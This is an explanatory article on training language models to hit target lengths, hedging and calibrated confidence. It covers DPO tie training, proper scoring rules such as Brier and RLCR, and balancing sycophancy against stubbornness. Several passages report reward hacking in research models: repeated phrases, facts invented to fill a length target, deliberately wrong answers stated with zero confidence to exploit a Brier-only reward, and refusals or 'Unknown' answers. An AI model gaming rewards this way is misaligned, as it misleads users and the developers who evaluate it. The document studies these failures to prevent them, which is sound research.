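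A model can also reach the target amount without giving readers the benefit it was meant to provide. Xin and colleagues saw models repeat phrases, which adds length but no reasoning. Fujikoshi and Okadome found that their trained models wrote more specific summaries but sometimes invented facts, apparently to include enough detail at the required length. One summary reversed what had happened in the article. Two judge models rated the English summaries slightly lower after training with the plateau or either proximity reward, even though the word counts had improved.

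The risk is greater for traits that a program can't count. A developer who rewards a moderate number of hedges may get a model that writes "probably" in front of facts it reliably gets right and states its guesses without hedging. A model that scores assertiveness would be harder to game than a phrase count, but it also makes errors, and training can push the policy towards responses that the scorer misjudges. The developer should check the trained model with a different measure from the one in the reward, preferably by having people judge the responses without knowing the target.

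## Can the training data teach a model where to stop?

Developers can also change the comparisons and leave the reward formula alone. If a model's answers are too long, a developer could add opposing pairs, in which the shorter answer is better. These keep pushing the reward's weight on length down. Adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers with different lengths, pushes that weight towards zero. Adding two-sided pairs, in which a moderate answer beats both a shorter one and a longer one, can teach a reward to peak at a moderate length.

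### Why ordinary pairs reward irrelevant traits

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study spurious traits, which accompany quality in the training data without contributing to it. They analyse a policy whose score is a weighted sum of features. If better responses tend to show more of a spurious trait, DPO generally gives that trait some weight, even when every label is correct. Adding more pairs from the same source doesn't remove that weight.

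For small margins M, DPO's loss is roughly (M − 2)²/8 plus a constant. This approximation is lowest when every pair has a margin of 2, however much better the winner is. Some weight on length can therefore help even out the margins.

Suppose the better answer always wins, by one quality point in half the pairs and by two in the other half. It is 100 words longer than the losing answer in three-quarters of the pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest. Minimizing this approximate loss gives a slope of 1.16 per quality point and 0.13 per hundred words, even though length contributes nothing to quality. In the running example, at β = 0.1, a slope of 0.13 would lengthen answers by about 32 words.

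This is compatible with Pukdee and colleagues' guarantee that unlimited comparisons recover the right probabilities, because the guarantee requires choices that fit Bradley-Terry, where raters often pick the worse answer when the two are close in quality. If such choices depend only on quality and the reward can represent quality, length gets no weight. Labels that always favour the better answer, even when the difference is small, don't fit Bradley-Terry.

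### Opposing pairs and ties

Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses to the data and balances their labels, without changing DPO itself. The developer either picks the "winner" of each pair at random or includes the pair twice, with each response as the winner once.

Let m be the longer answer's lead in score over the shorter one. A tie with both labels adds the loss

log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m).

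This loss is 1.39 at m = 0, 1.63 at m = 1 or −1, and 3.10 at m = 3 or −3. The minimum is at m = 0, so the correction stops once the two answers have equal scores. An opposing pair, in which the shorter answer is preferred, adds only the ordinary DPO loss, log(1 + e^m), which keeps falling as the shorter answer's lead grows.

For example, if the longer answer wins in 80 of 100 pairs that differ by 100 words, a reward based only on length gets a slope of log(80/20) = 1.39 per hundred words. The table shows the slope after the developer adds more pairs with the same gap, where half the ties are labeled as wins for the longer answer and half as wins for the shorter one.

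| Pairs added | Slope with opposing pairs | Slope with ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 200 | −1.01 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | −2.55 | 0.11 |

Sixty opposing pairs remove the bias toward long answers exactly, but 200 leave the reward favouring short ones. Like a linear penalty, opposing pairs work only in the right amount. Ties need many more examples but can't reverse the bias.

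The blog post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) compares the two methods. It points out that a developer has to name a trait to build opposing pairs against it, whereas ties can reduce the weight on any trait in which the tied responses happen to differ. Opposing pairs reduce the unwanted weight more per example, but their advantage is largest when that weight is already small.

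Ties also leave the weight on quality mostly unchanged, because the two answers don't differ in it. In the example with quality points, making 30% of the data ties with a 100-word gap cuts the weight on length from 0.13 to 0.08, while the weight on quality goes from 1.16 to 1.18. Ties with wider gaps work better. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analyse, a 30% share of ties cuts the spurious weight to at most 70% of its original size if ties vary in the trait as much as ordinary pairs do, and to at most 32% if their variance is five times as large.

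### Hotels and street numbers

To test tie training on a language model, the researchers had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. Street number, building age, lobby size and several other details didn't matter, but in the training data they correlated almost perfectly with quality (0.99). The researchers then tested the model with that correlation intact, removed and reversed.

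Some models were also trained on near-ties, pairs of hotels of almost equal quality. A tie was "informative" if its two hotels differed greatly in irrelevant details and "uninformative" if they differed little.

| Training | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

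Informative ties raised accuracy by 23 points when the correlation was reversed and didn't lower it when the correlation was intact. The extra data used to train the models with ties probably doesn't explain the gain, since the two kinds of tie gave different results with the same number of pairs.

The irrelevant details still had some influence. If they had none, removing or reversing their correlation with quality should hardly affect accuracy. With informative ties, however, the model was less accurate when the details varied at random than when their correlation with quality was reversed. Perhaps some details kept a positive weight and others a negative one, so their effects partly cancelled when the details varied together.

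Moya and colleagues also trained a small neural network on artificial data. With the correlation reversed, its accuracy was about 25%, and Thornley and colleagues report that it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs. The network was still much more accurate when the irrelevant features favoured the better option than when they favoured the worse one, but the gap shrank from about 70 percentage points to 45.

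Both experiments used small models and artificial preferences, so they don't show how well tie training would work on verbosity or sycophancy in a real chatbot.

### Who decides that two answers are equally good?

Developers could collect ties by letting raters mark two answers as equally good. Thornley and colleagues believe some companies already do this but leave the ties out of training. Developers could also ask a model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then have raters check that the quality stayed the same. Asking raters to choose between nearly equal answers would be riskier if they even slightly prefer longer ones.

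The same bias can also make tie labels wrong. Suppose raters overvalue length, so they call two answers equal when the longer one is slightly worse. Balanced labels then train the model to score those answers equally, which preserves the raters' bias.

A commenter on the post raises the related problem that developers can't observe true quality, only how good an answer looks to a careful judge. The reply concedes that tie training can't improve on that judge, though it can still reduce the weight a model gives to whatever impresses a hasty judge but not a careful one. Tie training can therefore correct what a model wrongly infers from good labels, but not errors in the labels themselves.

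### Choosing ties and reversing them

Ties with larger margins have a stronger effect on training. The slope of the tie loss at margin m is tanh(m/2), which is nearly eight times as large at a margin of 2 as at 0.2. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses this to pick ties from a large pool. It trains a model on ordinary pairs, measures the model's margin on every tie, and keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction. It then trains a new model on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

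They tested this on a version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task's training data, the safer of two responses always won and usually contained more emojis. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy without emojis. At test time, the safer response usually had fewer emojis. The table shows accuracy on test data with the correlations reversed, after training with 500 ties.

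| Choice of ties | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. A method that needs more computation, because it estimates how each tie would change the model, did about as well on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis. Selection saves training time, but the developer still has to build reliable ties and decide how many to use.

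*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) makes a bigger change. The method is meant to help a model recall facts it has recently learned. In each training pair, the chosen response was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own. But the model's own answer was factually correct in about two-thirds of the pairs in one dataset and 85% in the other. Those pairs are ties that differ only in style, so ordinary DPO makes a correct answer less likely because of how it is written.

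Their method has three steps:

1. A judge model checks whether the rejected answer agrees with the reference on the facts.
2. If it does, the method reverses the label, so the model's own answer wins.
3. Each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference.

If two in five pairs differ factually, the weight is ⅔. The two factual pairs push towards the reference style with a total strength of 2, and the three reversed pairs push against it with a total strength of 3 × ⅔ = 2, so the effects cancel. Randomly labeled ties would only weaken the push towards the reference style.

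The next table gives accuracy on questions about long stories, answered from memory, and on questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year.

| Training | Stories | Changing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.5% | 73.8% |
| Style-Debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

The story results use the best checkpoint of each model and, for ordinary DPO, its better settings. Style-Debiased DPO averaged 58.6% on stories over three runs. The changing-facts result comes from a single run, but the method also beat ordinary DPO on two other base models. A DPO variant that corrects only for length reached 57.3% on stories, so other differences in style probably mattered too.

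Reversed ties are opposing pairs added in a calibrated amount, but that amount is right only at the start of training. If training has given the correct facts a margin of 2, the factual pairs push towards the reference style with a strength of 0.12 instead of 0.5, while the reversed pairs still push against it with a strength of 0.5. With the factual margin held at 2, the two forces balance only when the reference style has a margin of −1, so the model learns to avoid that style.

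Yamamoto and Kawahara limit this drift by keeping training short. The reversed pairs also taught the model not to end its answers, because all the reference answers ended in the same way. Early versions repeated one sentence up to the length limit. Leaving the end of the response out of the comparison prevented this collapse, but 2.8% of answers still ran to the limit at the best point in training, and 14% did by the end. They didn't try random labels on the same ties, so it isn't clear which approach works better.

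### A trait with a target needs pairs on both sides

Ties suit a trait that shouldn't matter, such as a hotel's street number. But length does matter, and if ties reduce its weight to zero, answers in the running example stay at an average of 150 words, 50 short of the 200-word target.

In this example, three answers to the same question have 100, 200 and 400 words, and the 200-word answer is best. The table shows what a linear reward and a quadratic reward with a peak learn from different training pairs.

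| Training pairs | Straight-line reward | Quadratic reward with a peak |
|---|---|---|
| 200 beats 100 | Rises with every word | Peaks somewhere above 150 words |
| 200 beats 400 | Falls with every word | Peaks somewhere below 300 words |
| 200 beats both | Falls by 0.42 per hundred words | Peaks between 150 and 300 words |
| All three labeled as ties | Flat | Flat, so no peak |

The third row shows why two-sided pairs also need a suitable reward. The best straight line still ranks the 100-word answer first, because the 400-word answer is further from 200 and has more effect on the slope. With a quadratic reward, the peak lies between the midpoints of the two pairs, by the midpoint rule. Closer alternatives narrow the range. If 200 words beats both 150 and 250, the peak must lie between 175 and 225.

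The spacing between the answer lengths matters too. If the quadratic reward favors the 200-word answer over the 100-word and 400-word answers by the same margin, it peaks at 250 words. Replacing the 400-word answer with a 300-word one moves the peak to 200. Alternatively, many raters could judge each pair, because the percentage who prefer each answer can be used to locate the peak, as in the earlier quadratic example.

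True ties can also help. If the target is 200 words, answers of 100 and 300 words are equally good. A quadratic reward that scores them equally must either have its turning point at 200 words or be flat. One more pair, in which a 200-word answer beats a 100-word answer, shows that the turning point is a peak.

Two-sided pairs are more practical than a reward with a built-in target because raters only have to recognize the better answer, and the developer doesn't need a formula that measures the trait. The method could therefore also work for warmth or tone. But the pairs have to cover prompts that call for different amounts of the trait, or the model may learn one amount for all of them.

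### Experiments with two-sided data

Few experiments have trained on data that corrects a trait in both directions, and the closest ones concern agreement and confidence, not length. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had two small language models debate trivia questions. At each turn, the models wrote several alternative replies. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer later in that branch of the debate. The higher-scoring of two alternatives became the chosen response for DPO.

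Some of the resulting pairs reward keeping a right answer, and others reward accepting a correction. The researchers trained models on one kind alone or on equal numbers of both. They tested each model on debates where the other side was wrong and on debates where the other side was right.

| Training data | Mistral-7B: keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | Llama-3.1-70B: keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction |
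|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 66% | 55% | 62% |
| Accepting only | 21% | 63% | 42% | 66% |
| Resisting only | 65% | 22% | 51% | 14% |
| Both | 53% | 59% | 80% | 69% |

Training only on resistance made both models reject most valid corrections. It also didn't help the larger model keep its right answers, perhaps because some runs produced a model that refused to answer at all. Training on both resisting and accepting corrections improved the larger model on both tests. It made Mistral much better at keeping right answers and slightly worse at accepting corrections.

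Training on the balanced data also seems to have taught a rule for when to switch. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative alone predicted about 96% of its decisions to switch or stay.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) applied a similar idea to confidence. One model answered trivia questions, and a second model accepted or rejected each answer based on how confident it sounded. Right answers that the second model accepted and wrong answers that it rejected ranked highest, followed by right answers that sounded too unsure, and then wrong answers that sounded convincing. After the first model was trained on these preferences with DPO, people accepted 47% fewer of its wrong answers, with no significant drop in the right answers they accepted.

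This ranking oddly places a hedged wrong answer above a hedged right one, the reverse of OpenAI's order. The experiment also didn't compare two-sided data with data that penalized only overconfidence, so it doesn't show how much penalizing underconfidence contributed.

Other training sets correct errors in both directions. In Leng and colleagues' confidence pairs, the preferred option has high confidence for better responses and low confidence for worse ones. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes pairs for models that use software tools, in which the rejected responses include both invented tool calls and needless refusals.

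In all these datasets, the right behaviour is at one extreme or the other depending on the situation, such as accepting or resisting, or sounding sure or unsure. None includes a moderate response that is preferred to both a lesser and a greater response to the same prompt. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, training on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two pushed the model to 81 headings. A researcher could easily adapt the experiment by adding pairs in which three headings are preferred to four, to see whether the model stops near three.

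## How can confidence be rewarded for matching the evidence?

The right level of confidence is the chance that the answer is correct, so developers don't need to set a target by hand. A model that gets 70% of similar questions right should state 70%. A developer can't observe this chance for a single question, only whether the answer was right or wrong. But rewards called proper scoring rules are highest on average when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right.

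### The Brier score

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts, is minus the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is

−[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the score is highest at q = p and falls on both sides. This is the peaked reward from earlier sections with k = 1, except that the outcomes supply the target.

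The table compares the Brier score with three other rewards for a model whose chance of being right is 70%.

| Stated confidence | Correctness only | Minus the absolute gap | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.70 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −∞ |

A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it gives a model no reason to express doubt. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The Brier score penalizes the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so the model scores best on average by stating 70%. Penalizing the absolute gap instead would favour stating 100%. The logarithmic score is log q for a right answer stated with confidence q, and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also highest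 on average at 70%, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence scores −4.6, compared with −0.98 under the Brier score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess in an exam. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend this criticism of accuracy-based tests. Their remedy is a quiz in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points.

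Stating a confidence of 60% is like agreeing to answer in every quiz with a threshold below 60% and to pass in the rest. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that a weighted average of the scores from all such quizzes never favours a dishonest confidence over an honest one. If the weight on each threshold t is 2(1 − t), a stated confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This equals one point for being right, minus the Brier score.

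### Why accuracy needs its own reward

The extra point matters because, under the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. A model that is right with probability p and reports p as its confidence scores −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 at p = 0.7 but zero at p = 0. When Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero.

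RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) gives a model one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right.

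The two parts must be weighted carefully. Doubling the weight on the Brier score changes the expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. On questions this hard, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. With the logarithmic score and one point for correctness, the same happens when p is below about 65%, and no finite bonus for correctness removes the problem completely.

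Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B. The questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. The figures below are the model's accuracy after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
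| Correctness plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier weight cut accuracy by more than half on the hard questions but by a sixth on the easy ones. We would expect this pattern if the model stopped trying to answer the questions it was most likely to get wrong. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The doubled weight did no harm on one set of mathematics problems, but accuracy fell almost to zero on another.

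Damani and colleagues saw a similar collapse with the logarithmic score in an artificial guessing game, but not when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions like those in the table. Accuracy there was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with RLCR. They suspect that whether the collapse happens depends on the data and the size of the model. A developer who has to choose a reward in advance is safer with one that has no loophole.

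### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of them, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer the question. The model reasoned, answered, analysed what might be wrong with its answer, and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. The table gives calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, and the last three columns average results over six datasets that weren't used in training.

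| | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones, while the confidence of the model trained only on correctness did so no better than chance. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's calibration error was less than half that of correctness-only training, but at 21 points it was still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

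Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the instruction to reflect. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 37 points to 34. An RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an error of 9 points and used fewer than half as many tokens.

### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the loophole in another way. The model answers the question, then states a confidence from 0 to 10. It receives a logarithmic score, with the extremes clipped to keep the penalty finite. Training treats the answer as fixed and adjusts only the confidence, so the model can't learn to raise its score by giving wrong answers on purpose.

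On trivia questions, this cut the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 34.6 points to 2.3 and raised its AUC from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%. The two fixes by Leng and colleagues, which rely on judgments of quality instead of checked answers, left calibration errors of 33 and 36 points in the same comparison.

The results carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, the error fell from 44.8 points to 11.5. On everyday knowledge it stayed at about 29, although the AUC improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

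Damani and colleagues tried a similar design with the Brier score, training only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy did not suffer, but the error was 8 points and the AUC was 0.53, both worse than with RLCR. They had started from a model already trained for correctness, which may have made its confidence harder to change.

### When a miss in one direction does more harm

All proper scoring rules give the highest expected reward when stated confidence matches the true chance of being right, but they can differ in how much they penalize overstatement and understatement. The Brier score penalizes the two equally. Tan and colleagues also tested a rule that gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward under this rule by 0.13, and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under the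 Brier score, either error lowers it by 0.04.

This choice matters because models usually can't find the exact peak. In the experiments, rules that penalize overstatement more heavily generally produced less confident models, and rules that penalize understatement more heavily produced more confident ones. A developer of a medical product could therefore use the first kind to guard against overconfidence without setting a false target.

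But knowing which strategy earns the most reward doesn't ensure that training finds it. On the harder set of mathematics problems, the rule above reduced accuracy on the easiest questions from 53% to 33%, even though it gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly.

### Scoring what readers conclude

A number in a separate field is little help to someone who reads only the prose. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had already trained a model with a reward based on the beliefs its text gives readers. The model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader then uses only that paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

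If a paragraph leads a reader to give the correct diagnosis a probability of 60%, the reward is −0.51. A paragraph that confidently names the wrong condition might lead the reader to give the correct one a probability of 1%, for a reward of −4.6.

The training had two stages:

1. The researchers sampled many paragraphs on each topic from Llama 2 7B. Another language model merged them into one, turning the share of paragraphs that made a claim into a statement of confidence. They fine-tuned Llama on these merged paragraphs.
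2. They trained the resulting model with reinforcement learning. Because human readers would have been too slow, a pair of smaller models extracted the possible answers from each paragraph and estimated the probability a reader would give to each.

People who read the new model's paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a model trained only to be factual, with comparable accuracy. The training also carried over from trivia to scientific questions and biographies, where the model wrote sentences such as "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland."

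In the biographies, accuracy rose partly because the model made less precise claims. A vague claim is easier to get right, so a test that counts only right and wrong claims can reward a model for being vague. Band and colleagues' main reward limits this for the questions in the training data, since a vague paragraph doesn't help the reader answer them. It doesn't limit vagueness in claims that those questions don't cover.

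### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead aim to match the confidence a model expresses to its internal confidence. They call this faithful calibration, and a model can achieve it while being confidently wrong.

The model writes each answer as a series of sentences, each with a confidence score. The researchers estimate the model's internal confidence in each sentence from how much sampled answers agree, as Liu and Cohan did. They use the groups of answers generated by GRPO as the samples.

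The reward combines faithfulness with accuracy, factual calibration and correct formatting. "Metacognitive" refers to an extra step, in which the model predicts how faithful its own scores are:

1. Let F be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close enough to the internal estimate.
2. The model predicts this share, giving a number P.
3. The accuracy of the prediction is Z = 1 − (P − F)².
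4. If the answer is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Otherwise that part stays the same.

Suppose three of an answer's four sentences are scored as faithful, so F = 0.75, and the faithfulness part of its advantage is 0.2. A prediction of 0.75 doubles this to 0.4, while a prediction of 0.25 raises it to 0.35. Good self-assessment can therefore increase the advantage of an answer that is already faithful, but it can't make up for a lack of faithfulness.

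Liu and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 trivia questions. They had the model rate how well its wording matched its confidence on each question, then kept the questions with the highest and lowest ratings.

A second model then puts the scores into ordinary language. It receives the answer, a list of hedges suited to each sentence's score, and details such as the intended audience, then revises the whole text so that the hedges fit. This lets a developer change the style without repeating the training.

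The table shows how well expressed confidence matched internal confidence, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged over ten datasets.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: match | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Same rewards, no metacognitive step | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| After rewriting as prose | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

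For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve the match. Without the metacognitive step, Qwen did well on the trivia questions it had trained on and badly on most other datasets, so the step seems to help most with unfamiliar tasks.

Faithfulness and factual calibration can still conflict. For Llama, the average squared gap between internal confidence and correctness was 0.26 with metacognitive feedback and 0.20 without it. A user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs factual calibration.

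People preferred the rewritten hedges to those of an earlier fine-tuning method for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit in at least 95% of comparisons. But these judgments concern style and don't show what probability a reader would infer from each hedge.

### Where scoring rules fall short

Applying a scoring rule requires knowing whether the answer was right. This is possible for trivia and mathematics, but not for career advice or a judgment about a poem. Answers that are partly right also don't fit a rule with two outcomes.

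Errors in checking answers can train a model to state the wrong confidence. If the checker rejects one in ten right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is right 90% of the time scores best by stating 81% confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest extending their method by using a model as judge, or a reward model trained on human preferences, to assess answers. The stated confidence would then approach the probability that the judge approves the answer, so it would reflect any bias the judge has.

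RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt* also score only the confidence number a model states, so its tone may stay as firm as before. The metacognitive method addresses this by converting numbers into hedges afterwards, but words are less precise than numbers. Liu and Cohan found that larger models' hedges tended to fall into several distinct bands of internal confidence, while smaller models often had one dominant band. Several bands may be enough to separate a guess from a near-certainty, but not 70% from 80%.

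Readers also interpret words like "likely" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research in which people attached different numbers to the same phrase depending on context, expertise and subject, although averages over many people were fairly consistent. If the true chance is 75%, and one reader takes "likely" to mean 60% while another takes it to mean 90%, their average is right but each is off by 15 points. Giving the number along with the word would help both.

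A model can also be calibrated but uninformative. In the earlier example, a model got 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones right. If it states 70% every time, its calibration error is zero, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. Its average Brier score is higher when it states 95% on easy questions and 45% on hard ones (−0.15) than when it always states 70% (−0.21). The Brier score therefore rewards a model that can tell easy questions from hard ones for stating different confidence on each.

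A test with only one level of difficulty can hide poor calibration. Damani and colleagues' model trained only for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence in every answer, so it looked well calibrated on a dataset where it was right about 90% of the time. Developers should report AUC or a plot of accuracy at each confidence level as well as the calibration error.

### Could agreement be trained the same way?

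The same idea could apply when a user disputes an answer. The developer would have the model state a probability for each candidate answer after hearing the user's claim, then score those probabilities against the correct answer. None of the methods above does this, but the earlier example of a model that is 90% sure of A when a user says B shows how it would work. The table shows how much worse the expected Brier score is than that of the best possible response, depending on how much weight the model gives the user's claim.

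| Weight on the claim | User right 60% of the time | User right 95% of the time | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.335 | 0.168 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.124 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.173 | 0.103 | 0.138 |

The loss is zero only at a weight of 1, where the model gives the claim as much influence as the evidence warrants. The score penalizes both stubbornness and sycophancy, and the developer doesn't have to decide how agreeable the model should be. On a single question, the score may reward a lucky change of mind, but over many questions the model scores best by following the evidence.

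The training data would need users who are correct about as often as real users, or the model could again learn to reject valid corrections. The prompts would also need clues to reliability, such as a mention of a textbook or a lookup tool. Without these clues, a model trained on equal numbers of both users in the table would learn to give B a probability of about 28% for both, instead of 14% for one and 68% for the other.

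Like the other scoring rules, this one applies only to claims that someone can check. It could teach a model when to back down about a date or a dosage, but not how much to praise a business plan or sympathize with an angry user, which were among the problems with the GPT-4o update.
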